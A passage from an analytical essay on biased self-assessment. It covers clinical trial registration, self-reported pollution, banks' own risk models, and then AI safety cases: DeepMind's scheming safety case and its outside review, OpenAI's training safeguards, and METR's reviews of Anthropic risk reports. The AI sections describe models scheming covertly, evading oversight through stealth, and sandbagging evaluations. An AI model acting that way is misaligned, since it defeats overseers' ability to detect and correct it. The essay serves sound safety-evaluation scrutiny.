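The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%, far too large a drop to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as their main outcome, they could have reported success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate. This shows how much room there was to choose a flattering outcome, but it does not prove that the earlier researchers did so.

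Kaplan and Irvin say that this before-and-after comparison cannot establish cause. They considered several other explanations and thought most unlikely. Of the later trials, 64% tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones, so the later trials did not face harder comparisons. Journals' preference for positive results should have little effect, because researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials. Drug companies were still involved, contributing money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would normally make positive results more likely.

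Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care has improved, so a new treatment has less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators started most of the earlier ones. It may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

The trials' main outcomes also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a physical measurement such as weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest counted illnesses or deaths, which are usually harder to reduce. This change doesn't explain the drop, because among trials that counted illnesses or deaths, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

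A bigger problem for the registration explanation is that the institute had begun funding 18 of the 25 later trials before 2000, so some may have been registered when they were well under way. Registering a trial before publication is a weaker commitment than registering it before the first patient takes the drug.

Very large trials often show no significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 such trials (28%). By that standard, the earlier heart trials did suspiciously well and the later ones rather badly. Registration probably explains some of the drop, but these figures don't show how much.

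### Plants that estimate their own pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of industrial pollution in the United States. Plants that use more than certain amounts of any of 581 chemicals must report each year how much they release into the air, water or soil, according to *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the figures.

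Plants do not have to measure their releases. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe figures that plants calculate by subtracting the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. A small error in either amount can greatly change the result. Suppose a plant buys 1,000 tonnes of a solvent, of which 990 tonnes leave in its products and 10 tonnes are released. If the plant overestimates the amount in its products by 1%, it will report a release of only 0.1 tonnes.

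The EPA's *Latest Toxic Release Inventory Shows Continued Decline* (2003) put the reduction in reported toxic releases since 1988 at about 54.5%. If that is right, compulsory disclosure may have been a great success. A plant with an embarrassing figure would have had a reason to clean up, but also to find a more flattering way of calculating the figure.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show matching reductions. The comparison tested the accuracy of the reports, not whether the inventory changed the plants' behaviour. It is also less exact than the rechecks in Gujarat, because a monitor's reading depends on the wind and on other sources of the same chemical.

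Marchi and Hamilton therefore used another test, based on a pattern called Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' figures to show the pattern where the monitor readings had a similar one. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not, so they concluded that plants were probably not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

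The digit test does not show whether the figures were too low. Plants that rounded heavily or repeated last year's estimate might fail it without meaning to deceive. Some known errors in the inventory made plants look worse than they were. NACWA, an association of sewerage agencies, described companies that had reported neutralised acids as releases. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, sent a reporter to Portland because the data appeared to show dangerous amounts of cancer-causing pollution there, and the reporter found that none of it was true. The figures had been public on the EPA's website, yet there had been no outcry or enforcement.

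Carelessness could therefore plausibly explain much of the inaccuracy. Self-serving bias could still affect which errors remain, if managers recheck unfavorable figures more carefully than favorable ones. But the Portland case suggests that even embarrassing errors can go uncorrected.

The EPA says it calls plants that report the largest releases or the largest changes from the year before. These calls may catch a misplaced decimal point, but a plant that understates its pollution by the same amount every year would give the agency little reason to call. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) found the data 99% complete. Completeness is a much easier standard than accuracy, because a plant can meet it by submitting a wrong figure on time.

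Closer oversight may make self-reports more accurate. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014) also used Benford's law and found that lead reports became significantly more accurate after the EPA changed its rules on lead in 2001. This is another before-and-after comparison, so something other than the rule change may explain the improvement.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

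Banks must fund part of their lending and trading with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international Basel rules, many large banks estimate their risk with their own models, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital.

For trading, the estimate is a daily figure called value at risk. A bank that reports a value at risk of $10 million predicts that it will lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days, called exceptions, on which losses exceed the prediction. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year must hold capital equal to three times its value at risk, scaled up to a ten-day period. With five to nine exceptions, it faces more scrutiny and a higher multiplier, which reaches four at ten exceptions. At that point supervisors can also stop the bank from using its own model.

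*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the 0.63 expected of a perfectly accurate bank. But their average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and fell to 0.15 afterwards.

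Since the crisis surprised almost everyone, the researchers adjusted for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this means the bank was understating its value at risk by about 20%.

The relationship was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses and at banks whose share price had just fallen, which makes it harder to raise new capital. It was also stronger when the whole banking system was under stress, so the estimates were least reliable when supervisors most needed them. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

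Weak banks might just have worse models. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the point at which penalties begin. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to end the year without a penalty, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight will probably face extra scrutiny anyway and has less to lose from a few more. Banks with three or fewer averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. When the researchers compared only banks with two or three past exceptions and banks with four to seven, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48.

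They attribute the jump to incentives, because the quality of a bank's model should not suddenly change between three exceptions and four. This is reasonable but still an assumption, and the higher group had only 24 observations. Banks with more past exceptions could also have worse models to begin with.

The penalty schedule helps explain why a bank might understate its risk. Suppose its true value at risk over ten days is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million in capital. If it reports $80 million, it holds only $240 million. Even if it keeps understating and reaches the maximum multiplier of four, it will hold $320 million, just $20 million more than an honest bank. It will have to hold more than an honest bank only if its multiplier rises above 3.75. It also faces scrutiny and could lose permission to use the model, but a bank that is desperate for capital this month may accept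 both risks.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

Trading losses soon show whether a bank's estimate of its trading risk was too low. For loans, researchers can compare what different banks report about the same borrower.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, especially if it was large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. In an earlier version, they found differences of up to one percentage point in the average probability of default across a portfolio. The banks were judging the same borrowers, so safer customers do not explain the low estimates. However, capital levels were not randomly assigned, and a bank that sincerely thinks its loans are safe may also see less need to hold capital.

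*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) comes closest to isolating the effect of the rules. When Germany adopted new Basel rules in 2007, 45 mostly large banks chose to use their own models. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. The banks gave supervisors estimates of firms' chances of default for both approved and waiting portfolios, but for several years only the estimates for approved portfolios could lower a bank's capital requirement.

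Estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. Estimates for the waiting loans did not have the same downward bias. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates for the approved loans, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

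This is the best causal evidence among the three fields, although it comes from a staggered reform and not a randomised experiment. Banks did not move portfolios in a random order, but supervisors tended to approve the better models first, which should have made the approved estimates more accurate. Under-reporting was largest for apparently safe firms, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. It was also larger at banks that were short of capital or relied heavily on lending, and under a version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. It was smaller for the few firms with an outside credit rating, and Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more cautious with these firms because supervisors could compare the banks' estimates with the ratings.

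Banks reported the approved loans as safer than the waiting ones, yet charged more interest on them, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan prices less well than other banks' estimates did. Both findings suggest that lenders knew about risks that were missing from the reported figures.

The German evidence resembles the case of the engineer who believes 6% and reports 3%, but it is more complicated. When a portfolio moved to the new system, banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers. But in 2009, their estimates were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. A bank can have more than 100 risk models with thousands of settings, so its staff could make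 many small, defensible choices that each lower the estimate. The people who set the interest rates may also know things that the people who run the models do not.

### Why the rules had different effects

| | Heart trials | Chemical plants | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they disclose | The primary outcome in advance, then the result | A yearly estimate of releases | Risk estimates for loans and trading |
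| Who can check | Anyone who compares the article with the registry | The EPA, and researchers with data from nearby monitors | Supervisors, who see the models and the losses |
| How soon an error shows | When the article appears | Possibly never | Within months for trading, usually a year or more for loans |
| What an error costs | Credibility, and publication in journals that require registration | Usually little | More capital and scrutiny later |
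| Type of evidence | Before and after | Reports against monitors; before and after for lead | Causal under stated assumptions for the German loans and the trading penalties; otherwise correlation |

Banks understated their risk even though they had expert supervisors and their estimates were tested against events most quickly. Supervisors could see trading losses. If a bank's daily gains and losses followed a bell curve, understating its value at risk by 20% would produce about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three. But understating risk let the bank hold less capital immediately, while any penalty came later. Exposure is a weak deterrent when the penalty is little more than the capital the bank should have held.

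The German loans also show that an organisation can give the same audience accurate estimates at one time and distorted ones at another. A bank needed accurate estimates to win approval for a portfolio's model, but after approval, lower estimates saved it money. Its duty to report stayed much the same, while its incentive to be accurate weakened.

Chemical plants had no comparable formula under which a low figure brought financial gain. Their reports were unreliable instead because hardly anyone could tell a good estimate from a bad one. When errors seldom come to light, plants have little chance to learn from honest mistakes and little reason to fear being caught misreporting.

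Registration partly avoids both problems. Researchers name their outcome before they know which one will make the drug look best, much as participants in the lawsuit experiments read the file before they knew their side. A reader can then check the choice by comparing two public documents, without needing the patients' records. Before testing a model, an AI developer with a duty to report could similarly publish the score that would count as dangerous. But registration protects only the choices that researchers register, so they can still measure the right outcome badly or register a test they expect to pass.

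Another remedy is to rely less on self-assessment. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) recommend simpler rules for banks, such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital regardless of how risky the bank says its assets are. This ratio is much harder to manipulate, but it treats safe and dangerous loans alike. Regulators originally turned to banks' own models because simple rules encouraged banks to choose riskier loans within each category. The review also reports that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits how much banks can exploit their discretion.

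## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside review

Banks report their risk as a number, which supervisors can later compare with the banks' losses. A safety case is harder to check because it is an argument that a system is safe, often from a kind of accident that has never happened. The organisation that writes it also usually wants the system approved. Engineers wrote safety cases long before AI developers did, and one of the worst was for a British military aircraft.

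### An aircraft presumed safe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. He led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. The aircraft already had a safety case, which took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers, according to extracts from the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

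Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, but also a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the assumption turned the work into a search for old documents showing that the aircraft was safe, rather than for gaps in its safety. Neither the ministry nor QinetiQ, a company also involved in the process, asked intelligent questions. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

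Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method encourages such failures. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objection as confirmation bias, in which people who start from a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore evidence that doesn't. She has also suggested that regulators who read a safety case adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it.

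Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one also examines why the system may be unsafe. Some doubt that the bias is as serious as Leveson thinks. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why it doesn't badly affect the engineers who assess civil aircraft. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment in aviation and in industries that require safety cases, and saw no sign of a systematic bias. These are practitioners' impressions, though, and people who share a bias have difficulty noticing it. But Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, thinks it is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid the bias entirely.

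### DeepMind's argument

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, where an AI model covertly pursues goals its developers do not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals, so they did not have to prove that its goals were good, which is a much harder problem.

Phuong and colleagues argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to use facts about itself and its surroundings to achieve its goals. They then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

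| Step in the argument | Support that DeepMind offered |
|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | A comparison with human employees under ordinary oversight |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | "Expert consensus", citing two works |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient stealth | Poor results on five tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Poor results on eleven tests |

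The model scored two out of five for stealth and two out of eleven for situational awareness, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

The argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it can still hold if DeepMind is wrong about the other. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepMind has a 10% chance of being wrong about the model's stealth and the same chance of being wrong about its situational awareness. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. But this protection depends on the premise that a model needs both abilities to scheme. If there is a 20% chance that the premise is false, the argument has about a 21% chance of failing, nearly all of it from that premise. The errors also may not be independent, since a model that deliberately underperformed could spoil both sets of tests.

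### What six outsiders found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that held the safety case to the standards the reviewers would apply if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had much less contact with DeepMind than METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

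The reviewers first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then went through it step by step, looking for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Between them, they had noticed many of the problems on their first reading, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering had noticed more. Even a short review by experienced people might therefore find many problems.

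One problem was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In a separate paper, the company described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. This gap is serious, although DeepMind could easily fill it. A model probably needs far less skill at scheming to cause a billion-dollar outage than to threaten humanity, so the argument could hold at one threshold but not the other.

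DeepMind also left unclear where it meant to use the model. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose products include Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind did not specify which tools the model would have or who would check its work. It presumably knew some of this, so the gap may be only in what it published.

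The missing details matter for judging whether the test results carry over to real use, as well as how much harm is possible. DeepMind mainly tested the model on its own, but in practice other software gives a model instructions, tools and sometimes a memory of earlier work. That software could reveal where the model is running, or let it combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. A model that failed the tests of awareness and stealth might then have enough of both to cause harm. This concern is plausible, but Barrett and colleagues reached it by reasoning and did not test it on a working system.

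The weakest part of the argument is the premise about human employees. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, with no threat modelling or examples. In it, DeepMind argued that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to do the same.

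This analogy works only if companies oversee AI models at least as closely as people and the same oversight works equally well on both. DeepMind gave reasons to doubt this. AI models can work much faster than people, produce more code than anyone can review, and write code that reviewers do not fully understand. Companies may also cut back on oversight to save money. If these conditions don't hold, DeepMind has no good reason to set the bar for stealth so high, and a model could fail the tests and still be stealthy enough to do harm.

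### Two accidents as counter-examples

Barrett and colleagues also looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when faulty software it had introduced sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

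Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it does not refute the premise as they interpreted it, but CrowdStrike's is well above the threshold. Both were accidents, though, and whether an accident counts against the premise depends on what DeepMind was claiming.

In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals its developers did not intend. The diagram does not limit this claim to scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counter-example to that assumption, because a single faulty change got through and did enormous damage.

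Most of DeepMind's text makes the narrower claim that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The CrowdStrike case is weaker evidence against this claim, because nobody there was trying to deceive anyone. It does suggest that a saboteur might need little stealth, since she could disguise an attack as the kind of mistake that reviewers sometimes miss, but it doesn't show how often this would succeed. The Société Générale case, which Barrett and colleagues mention only briefly, is a closer match, because a trader at the French bank deliberately hid unauthorised trades.

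### How much the tests support

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at the tasks DeepMind set, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The eleven tests of situational awareness also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model that misses this once may well miss it every time, so nine failures would not be independent evidence.

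A model can also fail a test for several reasons. It may not have understood its situation, it may have understood but lacked the persistence or skill to act on it, or it may have been sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but offered no argument for ruling it out.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that DeepMind should argue that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. This would help if either ability alone could be enough for severe harm. DeepMind could already make this argument because the model did poorly on both sets of tests, though the evidence for each half would still be weak. The argument also would not cover harm that requires neither ability. For example, the reviewers describe an engineer who gives a coding assistant too much access and a colleague who then approves a change that brings down Google's cloud service. They consider this moderately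 plausible without further safeguards.

### Bias, an immature method or a research paper?

Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken any safety case that a developer writes for itself, but they do not accuse DeepMind of either. The best evidence of self-serving bias is that DeepMind overstated its evidence in three places, each time making the model look safer. It said it had threat modelling and examples to support its premise about oversight, but it had only an analogy. It also claimed expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness, although the works it cited do not establish how much awareness a model would need. Finally, the abstract calls Gemini 2.5 Pro "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the diagram omits "almost certainly".

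Other choices are harder to explain as bias. A company that only wanted to look good would have made a narrower main claim, because a narrower claim is harder to refute. The reviewers also mark 10 of the 20 defeaters they list as ones DeepMind had already noted, including sandbagging, weaker oversight of AI and the small number of people who took the tests for comparison. This is very different from the search for reassuring documents about the Nimrod.

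However, DeepMind did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable, and it still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. Listing weaknesses corrected most of the bias among students preparing for a lawsuit, but it helps little if the author can then leave the conclusion unchanged. DeepMind was also better at questioning individual steps than the overall design of the argument. Outsiders pointed out that one ability might be enough, that other software might supply what the model lacked, and that the main claim was broader than the evidence.

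Some of the gaps reflect an immature method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for advanced AI "nascent". Barrett and colleagues fault DeepMind for failing to prove that the model was not sandbagging, and note that engineers usually want the chance of a severe failure to be about one in a billion. Testing alone cannot realistically show this, because DeepMind would need about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident, even if every trial were independent and resembled real use. An impartial author would have the same problem. The reviewers accept that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

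Other gaps would be normal in a research paper, since a paper that proposes a new kind of argument does not need to list which staff will use the model. DeepMind's diagram refers to "AI model X" in "deployment Y", as a template would, and the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

But DeepMind also used the work to reassure the public about a real product, citing the safety case in its document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's technical report includes the stealth and awareness scores among its safety results and concludes that the model is "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. This ambiguity helps the company, intentionally or not, because it can present the safety case as evidence of safety and also tell critics that it was only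 research.

It is impossible to tell from a single document how much of this was bias, because an honest mistake and a self-serving one can look the same. In Gujarat, researchers could compare the same audit firms' reports on plants that had hired them and plants that had not. In a similar test here, DeepMind's researchers would assess a rival's model on the same evidence, to see whether they reached the same conclusion.

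### The reviewers' own interests

The reviewers had interests too. They work in AI governance and safety assurance, and they conclude that outside reviews like theirs are valuable. Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so their report that it revealed important concerns is also a self-assessment. They did not compare the method with a simpler one or ask a second team to repeat the review. For some of them, this review was their first work on a safety case.

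Trying to show that a system is unsafe counteracts the developer's bias but can introduce the opposite bias. Reviewers looking for faults can nearly always find some, especially if they judge what may have been a research paper by the standards for a deployment decision. The reviewers used Knight Capital as an example of severe harm even though its loss was below their own threshold, which may be a small instance of this bias.

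The reviewers had a reason to be gentle, because they depend on developers to publish safety cases and worried that harsh criticism would discourage publication. They praised DeepMind for its clear argument, its thoughtful tests and its decision to make the tests public, and called the safety case unusually explicit for a public justification for deploying an advanced model. They also admitted that their own formal exercise in weighing the evidence had produced nothing directly useful. Readers can check the main criticisms without trusting the reviewers, by seeing whether DeepMind defined severe harm or gave examples to support its premise.

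Barrett and colleagues thank DeepMind's Mary Phuong for clarifying the main claim, but report no response from the company to their criticisms. DeepMind might have been able to answer some of these with unpublished information, such as which teams used the model and how it monitored them.

The review also came late, nearly a year after the safety case. DeepMind had expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. Meanwhile, the company was trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, because those abilities make them more useful. The same abilities make a model better at scheming, so an argument that a model lacks them may quickly go out of date.

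### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before further training

OpenAI has since proposed writing safety cases much earlier. On 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI's guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

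卜淑情 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The documentation must cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains the model and monitors its actions. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The run stops automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority safety alert in time.

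The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's objection by making someone responsible for arguing that the system is unsafe. That person has not already defended the training run, so she should find it easier to criticise. But she still works for OpenAI and knows that a delay would be expensive. The leaders with a veto have the same conflict of interest, although a single sceptic among them could stop a run.

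OpenAI also plans to hold the senior leaders in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and to consider this in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to be careful, but also to avoid putting a serious weakness in writing. By contrast, Barrett and colleagues recommend naming the company as the author of a safety case instead of individual employees, and creating a no-blame culture in which staff can criticise the safety case freely. OpenAI's plan may work better if it judges leaders by how well they look for problems rather than by how few they report.

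In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, had doubted that the September proposal would be enough, but thought fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice. Under the guidelines, OpenAI would give auditors enough access to verify its safety cases and would publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. 卜淑情 mentions no requirement to publish the safety cases. Barrett and colleagues examined a developer's argument without needing its permission, which outsiders could not do if the safety cases were unpublished.

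OpenAI has also called for common standards that would require every company to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI did not specify how to enforce these standards or what role governments would play.

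## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The six outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company. Anthropic has gone further by letting outside reviewers read versions of its risk reports that the public cannot see. The reviewers work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. AI companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they sell use of a model. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies it reviews, but it still depends on developers for access.

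### Two reports on sabotage

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own because it has goals its developers did not intend. They wrote it for practice, as Anthropic's safety policy did not yet require one. They concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe in this way was "very low, but not fully negligible".

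Two colleagues and METR reviewed the report. METR received both the full and redacted drafts, so it could check whether the redactions made the argument look stronger than it was, which ordinary readers can't do. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the report's conclusion.

Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report in February 2026, about its new model Claude Opus 4.6. This time, according to METR (2026), METR also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and early results from tests it had not yet released. METR could therefore check part of Anthropic's argument against evidence that Anthropic did not control, which is a limited form of verification.

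METR thought Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, with some exceptions. Anthropic then sent a revised report, dated 3 March, which METR also reviewed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. It published both reviews and explained how they differed. If it had published only the second, readers could not have known what it thought of the first version, or how well Anthropic had assessed its own model without outside help.

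### A survey of 16 employees

METR's sharpest criticism was of a different report from the same month, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research and development, which might speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

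The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which METR examined in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest answer employees could choose was "under 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have had to give the same answer. A 45% chance would be alarming in a report that calls the risk very low.

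Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with only those five. One person never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

A follow-up can be reasonable, since people misread survey questions. But checking only the unwelcome answers shifts the result even if everyone replies honestly. Suppose 12 of 16 employees believe that a model can't do the work and four believe it can, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The survey will show six yeses and ten noes. If the company goes back only to the six who ticked yes, it will find the three who meant no and finish with three yeses. The correct count is four, but the company will miss the employee who meant yes and ticked no.

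The distortion is small here, but checking only the alarming answers can only lower their number. Patients who recheck only their bad test results introduce the same distortion. An employee who hears from the company only after giving an alarming answer might also guess which answer the company would prefer, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that some people would shift towards that answer.

METR also considered the survey's sample too small and its questions poorly framed, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. It thought the cited results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

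It also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, but a model that can't do this could still make human researchers much faster, and that alone could contribute to the danger. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have covered this possibility.

### The right conclusion for the wrong reasons

METR nevertheless accepted that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. But Opus 4.6 had by then been available for about three months, and METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not carry out research in key fields. Nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields, either.

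The evaluations are much better evidence than the lack of public reports, which we would also expect if a company had automated some of its research and kept quiet about it. Still, many people had access to Opus 4.6, and someone outside Anthropic would probably have noticed such a dramatic ability.

Anthropic's report reached the right conclusion through a poor process, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would have missed the problem. The process matters because Anthropic will presumably use similar methods for later models, and a survey that gives a reassuring answer about a safe model might also give one about a dangerous model. METR judged the method separately from the result, much as the forecasting researchers did when they compared process accountability with outcome accountability.

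METR recommended larger surveys with more neutral framing and finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence, especially measures that would give earlier warning of progress. It expected Anthropic to correct the count of the missing answer in the public report. As in March, it wrote an updated review alongside the original, but it advised readers to use the original because that version assessed the report as Anthropic had first written it.

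Anthropic could veto publication of the review. It evidently did not use this power to suppress a verdict that its evidence was inadequate, which counts in its favour. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer who wants her work published has a reason to choose gentler words. If a developer did veto a review, the public might never hear of it.

### What changed in August

In August 2026, Anthropic published its next risk report, which covered February to July and was 186 pages long. Several of its admissions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the company always understates its risks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the day after publication, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its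 classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction. Its best tests had saturated, meaning its models now scored too well for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. It had become much harder to argue simply that the model lacks the ability.

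The section on misalignment shows how much a long report can depend on judgments expressed in words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one central claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe bad goals that show up across many situations and that Anthropic has failed to detect. Four supporting claims use weaker terms:

| Basis for the claim | How unlikely Anthropic considers such goals |
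|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

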